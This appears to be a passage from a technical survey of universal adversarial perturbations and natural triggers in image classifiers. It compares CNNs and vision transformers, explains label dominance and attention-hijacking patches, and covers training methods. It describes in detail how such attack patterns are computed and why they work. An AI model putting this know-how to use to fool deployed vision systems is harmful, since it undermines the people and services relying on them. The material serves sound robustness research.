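Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed universal perturbations without choosing a target label, but the perturbations still sent many images to the same few labels, called dominant labels. They showed this in GoogLeNet by drawing a graph with an arrow from each label to the label that most of its images received under the perturbation. The graph split into separate clusters, and in each cluster most arrows led to a single label.

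### How strong label dominance is

*Dominant Patterns* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2021) measured what share of all images the dominant labels receive, which the graph does not show. It did this on VGG-19 for five ways of computing a faint pattern, each of which changed any pixel value by at most 10.

| Method | Images fooled | Share given the commonest label | Share given the five commonest |
|---|---|---|---|
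| NAG | 83.78% | 1.59% | 5.85% |
| GAP | 80.10% | 8.09% | 25.99% |
| Original 2016 algorithm | 77.80% | 15.67% | 35.01% |
| TUAP | 94.98% | 87.30% | 88.94% |
| Dominant pattern | 97.45% | 92.93% | 95.51% |

NAG and GAP train a second network to generate patterns. TUAP comes from *Understanding Adversarial Examples From the Mutual Influence of Images* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020). The last row shows the method of Ye, Qin and colleagues, which looks for a pattern that gives the same output when combined with any photograph as it gives alone. Without a pattern, the classifier would assign about 0.1% of the images to each label.

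The original algorithm fooled 78% of the images on this network, but its five most common labels received only 35% of the images. Most fooled images therefore ended up under other labels. NAG fooled even more images with almost no dominance by a few labels, so the reason universal perturbations exist may not explain why some of them act like triggers.

*FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) measured dominance on nine ImageNet networks. Its search, which also has no target label, makes the network's internal features for the perturbed image as different as possible from those for the original.

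| Network | Share given the commonest label | Share given the five commonest |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 35.18% | 60.64% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.15% | 84.49% |
| VGG-16 | 93.32% | 95.95% |
| VGG-19 | 93.45% | 94.78% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.24% | 91.64% |
| ResNet-152 | 86.42% | 93.16% |
| DeiT-Ti | 78.10% | 83.29% |
| DeiT-S | 63.79% | 74.12% |
| DeiT-B | 79.32% | 81.09% |

The three DeiT models are vision transformers and the rest are convolutional networks. AlexNet's pattern fooled the model on 97.77% of images but sent only about a third of them to one label.

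In all nine networks, the most common label for perturbed photographs was the one the network gave to the perturbation alone. Any explanation of why one label dominates has to account for this match.

### Which label becomes dominant

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would make them easy to reach from anywhere. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this idea on a network that recognises twelve classes of sound, mostly spoken commands. They classified a million random inputs, and the network labelled every one "silence", even though "silence" was never a dominant label. Total volume therefore does not explain dominance in this network, but the size of a region close to real recordings could still matter, because random noise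 is nothing like speech.

In the same study, Vadillo and colleagues found that blocking the dominant label can make another label dominant. In nine of ten runs, "left" or "unknown", and sometimes both, was dominant. When the researchers prevented the search from moving towards "left", "unknown" became dominant in nine of ten new runs. When they excluded both labels, the dominant label became "up", "right" or "go".

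Image classifiers also have several candidates for the dominant label. VGG-19's was "common iguana" when Ye, Qin and colleagues computed the pattern from ImageNet photographs and "spider monkey" when they used artificial images. In *FG-UAP*, it was "brain coral", as it was for GoogLeNet and VGG-16.

A dominant label is probably the easiest of many possible targets. Ye, Cheng and Huang added a target label to their search and tried eleven labels on VGG-16. "Brain coral" received 94% of the images, and the other ten labels received between 73% and 84%. One of those ten received 77% with this search but only 24% with the older method of Zhang, Benz and colleagues, so it had looked resistant only because the older method did poorly on it.

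### A worked example with a linear model

In a linear classifier, one can calculate the effect of a pattern by hand. The classifier has a separate set of weights for each label. It multiplies each input value by its weight and adds up the products to get the label's score. The target label's lead over a rival is

lead(x) = Σ (wᵢ,target − wᵢ,rival)·xᵢ + constant

Adding a pattern v raises this lead by

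gain = Σ (wᵢ,target − wᵢ,rival)·vᵢ

The photograph x does not appear in the second sum, so the pattern changes the score difference by the same amount for every image. If no value may change by more than ε, the best pattern adds ε wherever the weight difference is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. The score difference then increases by ε times the sum of the absolute weight differences.

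This example uses invented weights and scores. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the weights for the target and the rival differ by 0.05 on average, ignoring signs, and the pattern changes each value by 8/255. The target then gains 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8, on the rival. Suppose also that the amount by which the target trails the rival is normally distributed, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The target trails by less than 4.8 on about 93% of images, and the pattern puts it ahead on all of these.

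A 7 × 7 patch changes only 147 values but can change each of them much more. The table assumes an average change of 0.5 in the helpful direction.

| Pattern | Values changed | Average change | Average weight difference | Gain | Images with the target ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint, whole image | 3,072 | 0.031 | 0.05 | 4.8 | 93% |
| Patch, average place | 147 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.7 | 71% |
| Patch, favourable place | 147 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 5.9 | 99% |

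Each percentage includes the 0.6% of images on which the target leads without any pattern.

The faint pattern works because its thousands of tiny changes all shift the score in the same direction. If their signs were random, most would cancel out. With every weight difference equal to 0.05, the typical gain would then be only about 0.09, roughly 55 times smaller than with aligned signs.

The example also shows why the dominant label can match the label the model gives the pattern alone. Apart from constant terms, a linear model's scores for a perturbed image are its scores for the photograph plus its scores for the pattern. A strong enough pattern therefore sends most images to the label with the highest score for the pattern alone.

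When a linear classifier has only two labels, a single pattern pushes every image toward the same label, so all the images it fools receive that label. The pattern can fool at most about half of a balanced set of correctly labeled images, because it pushes images that already have that label further from the boundary.

The example leaves out several complications:

- The target has to beat every other label, and a pattern designed against one rival may do little against another.
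- The effect of a patch depends on the picture underneath. A white pixel pasted onto snow changes nothing.
- Values already close to 0 or 1 may not have room for the full faint change.
- A linear model uses the same weights for every image. In a deep network, the effect of changing a pixel depends on the rest of the picture, so a pattern that helps the target on one image could hurt it on another.

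For deep networks, the main difficulty is explaining why the same pattern pushes so many different images in the same direction.

### Shared directions at the boundary

The geometric explanation is that the boundaries between labels have a similar orientation around different images, so the same step moves many images across a boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on CaffeNet. For each image, they computed the shortest step that changes the label. This step is at right angles to the boundary. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds directions that a set of vectors share, and found that a small number of directions accounted for much of the variation among the steps.

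A random mixture of the 100 most important directions fooled nearly 38% of new images. A random vector of the same length drawn from all possible directions fooled 10%, while the universal perturbation fooled 85%. The shared directions therefore explain part of the effect. Vadillo and colleagues found something similar in speech. Random mixtures of up to 100 shared directions fooled about 48% of inputs, compared with 17% for mixtures of directions derived from random noise.

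In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved that one pattern can change the labels of most images under certain conditions. They assumed that the decision boundary near each image is flat, that the shortest step across it has length 1, and that these steps lie close to a space of m dimensions. Under these assumptions, there is a vector with a length on the order of √m such that, for most images, either adding or subtracting it changes the label. Random noise needs a length on the order of √d, where d is the number of input values. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels and 3,072 input values, m is 9, so the two scales are √9 = 3 and √3,072 ≈ 55.

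In deep networks, the shortest steps usually span more dimensions than there are labels. The theorem then guarantees only that a fairly large pattern exists, which does not explain why such small ones work.

### Boundaries that curve around the image

The curvature of the decision boundary can explain why small patterns work. Consider an image 1 unit from the nearest boundary. If the boundary is straight, moving the image parallel to it never changes the label. If the boundary is a circle of radius 50 around the region containing the image, the same movement crosses it after about 10 units. If the radius is 5, the movement crosses it after 3 units.

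In a second theorem, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that a small universal perturbation exists if the boundaries around many images curve in this way along the same directions. The theorem also predicts that random mixtures of these directions will usually work as universal perturbations.

They tested the prediction on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They used 100 training images to estimate the directions in which the boundary curves most sharply on average. Random mixtures of these directions fooled nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length that ordinary random noise needs. The original search algorithm had a similar success rate but required at least 2,000 images. Mixtures of the shortest steps fooled fewer images, so curvature explains more than the boundaries' shared orientation does.

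These theorems concern whether the label changes and do not predict the new label. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) supplied that prediction in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*. For each class, they measured the curvature of the boundary between that class and all the others, using four combinations of network and dataset, all with small images.

Moving images along the most positively curved directions sent a growing share of them into the class. Moving them along negatively curved directions sent images out of it, and flat directions had almost no effect. In one CIFAR-10 network, adding a mild diamond pattern to a picture of a deer made the network label it "frog", and the pattern had a similar effect on other pictures.

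The response curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. Jetley and colleagues express this as

score(image) ≈ G(part along the direction) + H(rest of the image)

This is close to the linear example, in which the pattern's contribution was also separate from the photograph's, but here G is a curve instead of a straight line. Subtracting the pattern tests this difference, because in a linear model it pushes images away from the target. Jetley and colleagues found that the curves were often roughly symmetrical, so adding and subtracting the pattern both raised the score of the same class. However, they had selected the directions for their curvature, so this result does not show that patterns found by other searches behave the same way.

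If each strongly curved direction favours a particular class, an untargeted search that uses curvature will tend to push images towards one class. The dominant labels should then be those with the most strongly curved directions. Jetley and colleagues' main experiments do not test this, because they do not compare each label's curvature with how often untargeted searches reach it.

### Patterns that outweigh the photograph

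Another explanation is that the pattern has features of its own, and the network responds to them more strongly than to the photograph's features. Zhang, Benz and colleagues compared a network's label scores for a photograph, a universal perturbation, and the two combined. The scores for the combined image correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and only weakly with those for the photograph, even though a person looking at the combined image sees little except the photograph.

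That result concerned targeted patterns and the general idea of universal attacks, but it is more puzzling for one label to dominate when there is no target. A follow-up, *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021), found that untargeted patterns behave similarly. The average scores over all perturbed images were roughly proportional to the scores for the pattern alone, as expected from the linear example.

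Ye, Qin and colleagues tracked the internal features of perturbed images through the layers of VGG-19. Across 10,000 test images, these features gradually became less like those of the original photograph and more like those of the pattern. The pattern dominated the features by the end of the convolutional layers, before the final layers that produce the label. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) reports that universal perturbations also sharply lowered the entropy within layers in several models, and interprets this as the network becoming more certain of its answer earlier.

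Some of this evidence is close to circular. If a pattern sends 93% of images to one label, the scores for those images must resemble each other, and they will probably resemble the scores for anything else that gets that label. The pattern's success may therefore cause the correlation rather than result from it.

An experiment by Vadillo and colleagues avoids this problem. They computed patterns that the speech network assigned to a chosen class with high confidence, without using any recordings. When they added these patterns to real recordings, the average fooling rate ranged from 17% to 33% depending on the class, and 83% to 96% of the fooled recordings received the chosen label. The best targets were "left" and "unknown", which had usually dominated in the untargeted searches. A pattern therefore only has to be a strong example of a class to have some universal effect, and the network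 is more sensitive to some classes than to others. The ordinary universal perturbations did only slightly better than the best of these patterns, with an average fooling rate of 38%.

A second test comes from Ye, Qin and colleagues, who kept the convolutional layers of an ImageNet VGG-19 fixed and retrained only the final layers to classify CIFAR-10 images. The new classifier was 87% accurate on ordinary images. When they added a pattern computed on the original network, it labelled 99.99% of the images "frog". On the original network, such patterns had produced "common iguana", which is not a CIFAR-10 label. The pattern must have overwhelmed the photographs in the shared layers, and the new final layers only determined which label this produced.

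This shows that dominance does not require anything special about the original label. It does not refute the geometric explanation, since the new classifier's boundaries also depend on the shared layers.

A pattern's success still depends partly on the photograph. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports an average fooling rate of 46% for its patterns on VGG-16, with rates below 20% for 77 ImageNet classes and above 80% for 37. The linear example allows for such differences, because some classes may trail the target by much more than others. The feature explanation doesn't easily account for NAG, whose patterns fooled the classifier on 84% of images without producing a dominant label. These patterns may disrupt the photograph's features without adding strong features of any one class.

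### Features that collapse to a common point

Ye, Cheng and Huang connect universal perturbations with neural collapse. Late in training, the features in the network's last hidden layer become almost identical for all images of the same class, close to the class average. If most photographs of a dog have nearly the same features in that layer, a pattern that works on one should work on the others too.

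If this explanation is right, the search should need very few images per class. When Ye, Cheng and Huang reduced their search set from 50 images per class to one, the fooling rates of six convolutional networks fell by less than one percentage point. Targeting the last hidden layer also produced fooling rates one to three points higher than the best earlier methods, though other differences between the searches may account for part of the gain.

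The researchers also compared the spread of features within classes with the spread between classes, and found that the features were more tightly clustered after the perturbation than before. But they sorted the perturbed images by the labels the network had given them, and images that receive the same label are likely to have similar features anyway.

A larger problem is that neural collapse brings together images of the same class, whereas a universal pattern has to work across classes. In another of their own tests, Ye, Cheng and Huang searched for patterns using only 32 images, with random rotations and flips to add variety. Those images covered at most 32 of the 1,000 classes, yet the resulting patterns fooled 88% to 97% of images. Similarity within a class cannot explain why the patterns worked on the other 968 or more classes.

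Ye, Cheng and Huang conclude that the pattern exploits the collapse within classes and causes a collapse between them. Saying that classes collapse together describes label dominance accurately but does not explain it. If neural collapse is an important cause, a network should become more vulnerable as the collapse progresses during training. Researchers could test this by computing patterns at several stages of training.

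### Regularities in the training data

The other explanations mostly describe the network after training, but Tao and colleagues point to the training data. If the pictures of one class often share a colour, a texture or some other low-level regularity, training rewards the network for associating it with that class. A pattern that contains a concentrated form of the same regularity could act as a trigger.

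Jetley and colleagues' results support the first part of this argument. When they kept only the image components along the most curved directions, a relatively small number of directions was often enough for the networks to classify most images about as well as before. The flattest directions were far less useful. This also held for test images, so the networks had learned real regularities and not just quirks of the training set. Jetley and colleagues conclude that removing the vulnerable directions would also reduce accuracy.

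This is compatible with the finding by Park and colleagues that a new classifier learns little from universal perturbations, because a few hundred directions together can contain most of the information needed to classify images even if a single pattern contains very little.

Two findings fit this explanation. Patches have transferred successfully between CIFAR-10 models, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that LeNet and another CIFAR-10 network share some of their strongly curved directions. On ImageNet, three of the nine networks in *FG-UAP* had the same dominant label, but the other six each had a different one, so the data alone cannot determine which label becomes dominant.

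Ye, Qin and colleagues call their patterns independent of data because they could compute them from other image collections. The fooling rate on VGG-19 was 97.30% with photographs from MSCOCO and 97.45% with those from ImageNet, so the choice of images used to compute the patterns matters little. The comparison doesn't test the effect of the training images, which were the same in both cases and had already shaped the network's weights.

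Training a network on the same pictures with randomly shuffled labels could test the role of the data. The colours and textures would remain but would no longer predict the label. If small universal patterns still sent most images to one label, features that predict the label could not be the main cause.

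## Differences between architectures

Small universal patches work better on some classifiers than on others, even when the classifiers were trained on the same images. One possible cause is the architecture (the arrangement of layers in the network). A controlled test would compute universal patches for several architectures with the same training data, training recipe and accuracy. Most of the available evidence does not come from such a test, because either the models have different training histories or each patch had to work on only one image.

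### A ranking of the CIFAR-10 models

The survey by Tao and colleagues includes a table of success rates for universal patches on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, grouped by family. Models in a family share an overall layout but differ in details such as the number of layers.

| Family | Models | Lowest and highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 91.89%, 95.54% | 94.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 1 | 90.56% | 90.6% |
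| ResNet | 5 | 85.11%, 94.99% | 90.3% |
| RepVGG | 1 | 89.67% | 89.7% |
| DenseNet | 1 | 86.64% | 86.6% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 3 | 80.11%, 88.04% | 83.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2 | 78.19%, 78.63% | 78.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 1 | 75.89% | 75.9% |

This ranking is weak evidence about architecture. Each rate comes from a single downloaded model, and the training recipes differed. Each rate is also the best of five or six randomly chosen target labels, so a model may rank higher only because its random labels included its weakest one. The five ResNets differ by almost ten percentage points, half the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking.

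Two architectures, VGG-11 and VGG-13, appear twice in the sample. Patches succeeded on 94.39% and 95.54% of images for the two VGG-11 models, and on 95.06% and 95.40% for the two VGG-13 models, so the high VGG rates are probably not peculiar to one model. But photo filters succeeded on 94.41% of images for one VGG-11 model and 29.51% for the other, so two models with the same architecture can respond very differently to another kind of trigger.

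The ranking of architectures by attack success also depends on the kind of trigger. Blended overlays succeeded on 98% to 99% of images for the two MobileNetV2 models, which rank near the bottom for patches, but on 61% to 62% for ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50.

### Triggers shared within a family

Tao and colleagues also tested whether models from the same family share weaknesses. They computed patches and style changes on two models from one family at once, then applied them to other models inside and outside that family.

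The patterns from two VGG networks worked well on all the VGG networks and much less well on most others, except for the label-specific patch, which worked across families. DenseNet patterns behaved similarly. ResNet patterns worked reasonably well on ResNet-34, the one ResNet left out of the search. The two ResNet patches also had high success rates on VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, but not on the smaller VGG-11 and VGG-13. The researchers suspect that these patches exploit features that larger networks usually learn.

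They conclude that the dataset matters more than the architecture, which Tao and colleagues had already called "less important" in the 2022 preprint. The tests show that architecture affects which patterns transfer, but not how easily a search finds a new pattern for each architecture. A model that resists patches made for another family of architectures may have equally small patches of its own.

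All the models in these tests were convolutional networks. Tao and colleagues separately trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Triggers found on a ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer, while triggers found on the transformer worked to some extent on the ResNet-50. One label-specific trigger, which makes models classify dogs as cats, succeeded for 80.40% of images on the transformer and 72.40% on the ResNet-50. Dogs are easy to misclassify as cats, so this trigger may transfer better than most.

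The transformer's trigger contained recognisable features of the target class, while the ResNet-50's looked like random pixels. The researchers think this explains why transfer worked in only one direction. But convolutional networks can also yield recognisable patterns. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) saw no target objects on either kind of network when they computed patches for one image and one position. When they computed patches for many images and positions, parts of the target appeared on both kinds. A ResNet-50 trigger computed this way might transfer to a transformer better than the random-looking one did.

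### How a patch acts in a convolutional network

A convolutional network applies small filters, often 3 × 3, at every position in the image. In the first layer, a patch can affect only the filter outputs at or next to its own pixels. Later layers combine neighbouring outputs, so the affected area grows with depth.

Pooling then merges the outputs from different positions. For a 224 × 224 image, ResNet-50 averages its final features over a 7 × 7 grid, so the score for a label is the average of 49 local scores plus a constant. If a patch changes only four of them, each has to rise by about 12 to raise the average by 1. This is possible because the filter outputs have no fixed upper limit, but the patch has to produce very strong features.

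Gu and colleagues found that patches fooled ResNets more often near the centre of the image than near the corners. The main object is usually in the centre, so they repeated the test with photographs whose objects were in the corners, and the centre was still the most vulnerable area. They suggest this is because central pixels affect more of the network's later outputs than corner pixels do. Transformers were about equally vulnerable everywhere, even when the main object was in the centre.

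### How a patch draws attention in a transformer

A vision transformer typically cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 tiles of 16 × 16 pixels. Researchers also call these tiles patches. The network converts each tile into a list of numbers called a token, and many versions add a class token that collects the information for the final label.

Attention then lets every token draw on all the others. Each token provides three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The output for token i is a weighted average of the values:

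output i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·valueⱼ,  with aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢₖ)

Here zᵢⱼ measures how well the query of token i matches the key of token j. If all 197 tokens match equally well, each gets a weight of about 0.5%. If a patch raises the match for its own tile by 5, that tile's weight rises to 43%, and an increase of 8 raises it to 94%. A patch on one tile can therefore dominate the output without changing the other 195 tiles.

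*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains how one tile can draw attention from most tokens at once. The queries can form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. If a patch moves its own key towards the queries, it becomes the best match for nearly all of them. Large weights make this easier because they amplify small changes in the tile. In the first layer of a ViT-B transformer, the largest amplification by the combined query and key weights rose from about 0.8 before training to 61 afterwards.

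This amplification does not predict vulnerability on its own. DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B but was trained differently. Its amplification reached 175 and was higher than ViT-B's in all six layers that Lovisotto and colleagues list, yet it withstood their patches better.

Ordinary patch searches tend to miss a transformer's vulnerability to patches that draw its attention. The softmax is often saturated, so small changes to the patch barely alter the attention weights. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through these weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. They therefore added a loss term that directly rewards a match between the queries and the patch's key. Trigger inversion that uses only the classification loss could fail in the same way and overestimate the size of a transformer's smallest natural trigger, although Lovisotto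 and colleagues did not test universal patches.

Several results from Gu and colleagues support the attention explanation. They divided every z by a number greater than 1, which evens out the weights. This change made transformers harder to fool and hardly reduced their ordinary accuracy. In the example above, dividing by 2 lowers the weight of 94% to 22%. Swin, a transformer that limits attention to small windows, and MLP-Mixer, which also cuts the image into tiles but has no attention, were about as robust as the convolutional networks. LeViT, which combines convolution and attention, fell between the two groups.

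The gradient maps give weaker support. The strongest gradient fell inside the patch in 8.3% of cases on a transformer, compared with 0.17% on a ResNet. A random location would fall inside it about 0.5% of the time. The transformer's rate is clearly higher, but its strongest gradient was still outside the patch in most cases.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) traces injected triggers through transformers by computing the average change that a trigger causes in each layer and adding it to the layer's output for clean images. For fixed patch triggers, adding the change to all tokens produced the target label even in early layers. Adding it to the class token alone had little effect until later layers, where the success rate rose sharply over two or three layers. This is consistent with the patch first affecting its own tiles and attention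 later carrying the effect to the class token. The experiments used poisoned models, so natural triggers may behave differently.

### Patches computed for one image

Gu and colleagues made the best-controlled comparison of the two designs. They trained DeiT transformers and ResNets of roughly similar size on ImageNet with the same recipe. ResNet-50 reached 78.8% accuracy and DeiT-small reached 79.9%. They then replaced one or more 16 × 16 tiles in each image with patches computed specifically for that image. They tested only images that both networks had classified correctly, and counted any wrong label as a success.

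| Tiles replaced | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
| 2 | 59.3% | 95.4% | 73.8% | 95.8% |
| 4 | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |

When each image had a randomly chosen target label, an optimised patch covering one tile succeeded on 7.4% of images for ResNet-50 and 24.9% for DeiT-small. The transformers did better against unoptimised damage, such as noise. With 96 of the 196 tiles damaged this way, the fooling rate was 18.2% for ResNet-50 and 7.4% for DeiT-small. Attention can give such tiles a low weight, but an optimised patch can increase the weight it receives.

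Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 16 × 16 patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images, again with a new patch for each image. The table gives accuracy on the patched images. The strongest attack on the transformers includes the attention term, which does not apply to ResNet-50.

| Network | No patch | Standard attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | 49.0% |
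| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 × 384 input | 82.0% | 58.8% | 39.8% |

On the larger input, the patch covers 0.17% of the image instead of 0.5%. The DeiT-B for this size kept more accuracy than ResNet-50 under the standard attack but less under the strongest one, so a weaker attack can reverse the ranking. Placing the patch in a corner also favours ResNet-50, and Lovisotto and colleagues note that a central patch could do more damage to a convolutional network. Patch position is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Gu and colleagues found higher fooling rates for DeiT-tiny than for ResNet-18 across patch positions.

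None of these patches had to be universal. Gu and colleagues avoided universal patches because such patches fool very few images when they cover only one tile. But when they applied finished patches to other images, patches of 112 × 112 pixels, a quarter of the picture, fooled ResNet-50 on 8.1% of them and DeiT-small on 13.4%. ResNet-18 was fooled on 10.6% and DeiT-tiny on 21.5%. Transformers were again more vulnerable, but each patch had been optimized for only one image. Lovisotto and colleagues also cite earlier work that judged transformers more robust than convolutional networks, including against universal patches.

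### Alignment with the tiles

A transformer's response to a patch depends on how the patch lines up with the tiles. The first step multiplies each pixel by a weight that depends on its position in its tile. If a 16 × 16 patch that exactly covers one tile moves by 16 pixels, it covers the next tile and each pixel is still multiplied by the same weight. If it moves by only one pixel, every pixel is multiplied by a different weight, and 16 of the 256 pixels move into the next tile.

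Gu and colleagues measured how often patches still worked after such shifts:

| Shift along one axis | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.06% | 0.27% | 0.22% | 2.54% |
| 16 pixels | 0.31% | 8.43% | 0.46% | 29.15% |
| 32 pixels | 0.48% | 4.26% | 0.56% | 18.19% |

The paper describes patches that land exactly on another tile as still "highly effective", which overstates their effect on DeiT-small. Alignment also mattered for patches of 112 × 112 pixels, which cover 49 tiles. For DeiT-tiny, these worked on 12.75% of images after a shift of 4 pixels, compared with 54% after a shift of 16.

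In the table, patches computed for one image and place stopped working after a one-pixel shift, on the ResNets as well as the transformers. This suggests that such patches need exact alignment on both architectures, although *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, a 2023 paper on the same problem, presents that need as a difference between transformers and convolutional networks. The transformers differ in that some patches work again after a shift of a whole tile.

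Gu and colleagues also computed patches for random places in the image, where a 16 × 16 patch usually covers parts of four tiles. The fooling rate for DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, which they report was still higher than the ResNet's. Aligned tests therefore exaggerate the difference between the designs when an attacker cannot control the exact position. A patch at least 31 pixels wide always covers at least one whole tile, but which part of the pattern falls inside that tile depends on the position. A universal patch printed as a sticker would have to work with all these alignments.

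### Universal perturbations on transformers

*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) tested universal patterns without a target label. The patterns were faint, changing no pixel value by more than 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. The table gives the share of misclassified images. Its first row gives the share without any pattern, calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

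| Pattern computed for | ViT-B | ViT-L | Mixer-B | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 9.3% | 10.7% | 13.8% | 16.3% | 7.0% |
| ViT-B | 93.9% | 32.7% | 95.7% | 46.4% | 37.2% |
| ViT-L | 42.1% | 84.8% | 95.6% | 41.6% | 31.7% |
| Mixer-B | 16.6% | 14.9% | 98.6% | 43.3% | 30.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 13.5% | 11.6% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 63.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 12.0% | 95.4% | 63.4% | 91.9% |

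Faint universal patterns worked about as well on the transformers they were computed for as on the ResNets they were computed for, so the transformers' greater vulnerability to small patches does not extend to these patterns. The transformers did better than the ResNets against faint changes computed separately for each image. With changes limited to 0.3 on the 0 to 255 scale, the error rate was 63.6% for ViT-B and 86.3% for ResNet-50. *Patch-Fool*, a 2022 paper, similarly found that which design is more robust depends on how densely and strongly an attack changes each tile.

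The ResNet patterns barely raised the transformers' error rates, but the transformer patterns raised the ResNets' error rates by 25 to 30 percentage points. Tao and colleagues saw the same asymmetry with their CIFAR-10 triggers. Benz and colleagues used models with different training histories, including transformers pretrained on a much larger dataset, and they acknowledge that they could not rule out causes other than architecture.

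One group of researchers suggests that convolutional networks are vulnerable partly because they respond to a feature wherever it appears. To illustrate this, they trained small networks on two images, one with a vertical stripe and one with a horizontal stripe. Attacks on the convolutional network produced stripes all over the image, while attacks on a fully connected network mainly produced one stripe in the centre. Attacks on a transformer produced square tiles. The researchers call the link between this behaviour and vulnerability vague.

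Every pattern gave the Mixer models error rates above 95%, whichever network it came from, and Benz and colleagues have no clear explanation. When they instead computed changes separately for each image, attacks from ResNet-50 fooled Mixer-B on only 28.4% of images, even though the limit on pixel changes was higher, at 16. A control with random noise of the same strength would show whether Mixer is weak against universal patterns in particular or against almost any change of that size. Mixer resisted small patches in tests by Gu and colleagues, which makes a general weakness less likely, but those patches left most of the image unchanged.

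*FG-UAP* measured label dominance, the tendency of misclassified images to share one label, which these error rates do not measure. Label dominance on the three DeiT transformers fell within the range of the six convolutional networks.

### Tests from 2025

Recent papers have not settled which architectures are easiest to fool, and the order can change with the models and test conditions. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) tests faint patterns computed on AlexNet against four other convolutional networks. For all six search methods, the patterns fooled VGG-16 most often and ResNet-152 least often. With the paper's own method, the rates were 68.20% and 38.91%. In the 2016 measurements by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, however, the pattern for CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, fooled ResNet-152 more often than VGG-16.

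*Vision Transformers* (2025) tested patches that make transformer classifiers miss people in photographs. The miss rate with a patch ranged from 40.04% to over 99%. The lowest rate was for a ViT-B model pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, while its ImageNet-1k counterpart had a rate of 66.40%. Because transformers can differ this much, it is risky to judge the architecture from a single downloaded model.

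## Differences between training methods

Two classifiers with the same architecture can differ in how easily a single pattern fools them, because training determines their weights. For example, the transformers DeiT-B and ViT-B share a design but differed greatly in their resistance to small patches. Training methods can differ in routine settings, such as the number of images processed at once, or in whether they deliberately add altered images so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. A fair comparison of two methods requires searching for a new pattern on each model, because a pattern taken from another model only tests whether the two models share a weakness.

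### Retraining one network with different settings

Tao and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from a public code repository and retrained it from scratch, changing one setting at a time and trying two values for each. The retrained models' accuracy stayed within 2% of the original's. The researchers then applied the four triggers from their transfer test, which were universal and label-specific versions of a patch and of a style change.

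| Setting | Original value | Effect of changing it on the triggers' success |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size (images per weight update) | 256 | about 20 points lower |
| Epochs (passes through the data) | 100 | small |
| Learning rate (size of each update) | 0.01 | small |
| Weight decay (pull of the weights towards zero) | 0.01 | small |
| Optimiser (rule for computing updates) | SGD | noticeable for the universal patch with Adam |
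| Schedule for the learning rate | short rise, then cosine-shaped fall | noticeable for the universal style change |

Batches of 64 and 128 had about the same effect, and even then the triggers worked on roughly half the images or more.

The experiment is flawed because the researchers did not search the retrained models for new triggers. They reused triggers they had computed on the original ResNet-18 together with two other networks, so the 20-point drop measures how well those triggers transfer to the retrained models. Tao and colleagues suspect that smaller batches lead the network to learn different low-level features. If so, a new search might find equally effective patches for those features, which would mean that smaller batches had not made the model safer.

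The results are more informative where the old triggers kept working. A patch that sends half of all images to one label is a natural trigger of the retrained model, even if the researchers found it on another model. The experiment therefore supports their conclusion that ordinary changes to the training method do not remove natural triggers, but it cannot show which method leaves the fewest.

In the survey's new searches on separately trained pairs of VGG-11 and VGG-13 models, patches did about equally well on both models of a pair, but the success of the sunrise-like style change differed by 15 to 24 percentage points. This is some indirect evidence that ordinary training differences may matter more for style triggers than for patches, although the random choice of target labels could also have produced these gaps.

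### Adversarial training

Adversarial training shows a model images that an attack has altered, together with their correct labels. For every image in a batch, the trainer computes a separate small change that raises the loss as much as possible, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The aim is to find weights w that solve

min over w of the average over images of  max over ‖vᵢ‖ ≤ ε of  L(f(xᵢ + vᵢ), yᵢ)

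where vᵢ is the change to image xᵢ, yᵢ is the correct label, and ε is the largest change allowed, or the training strength.

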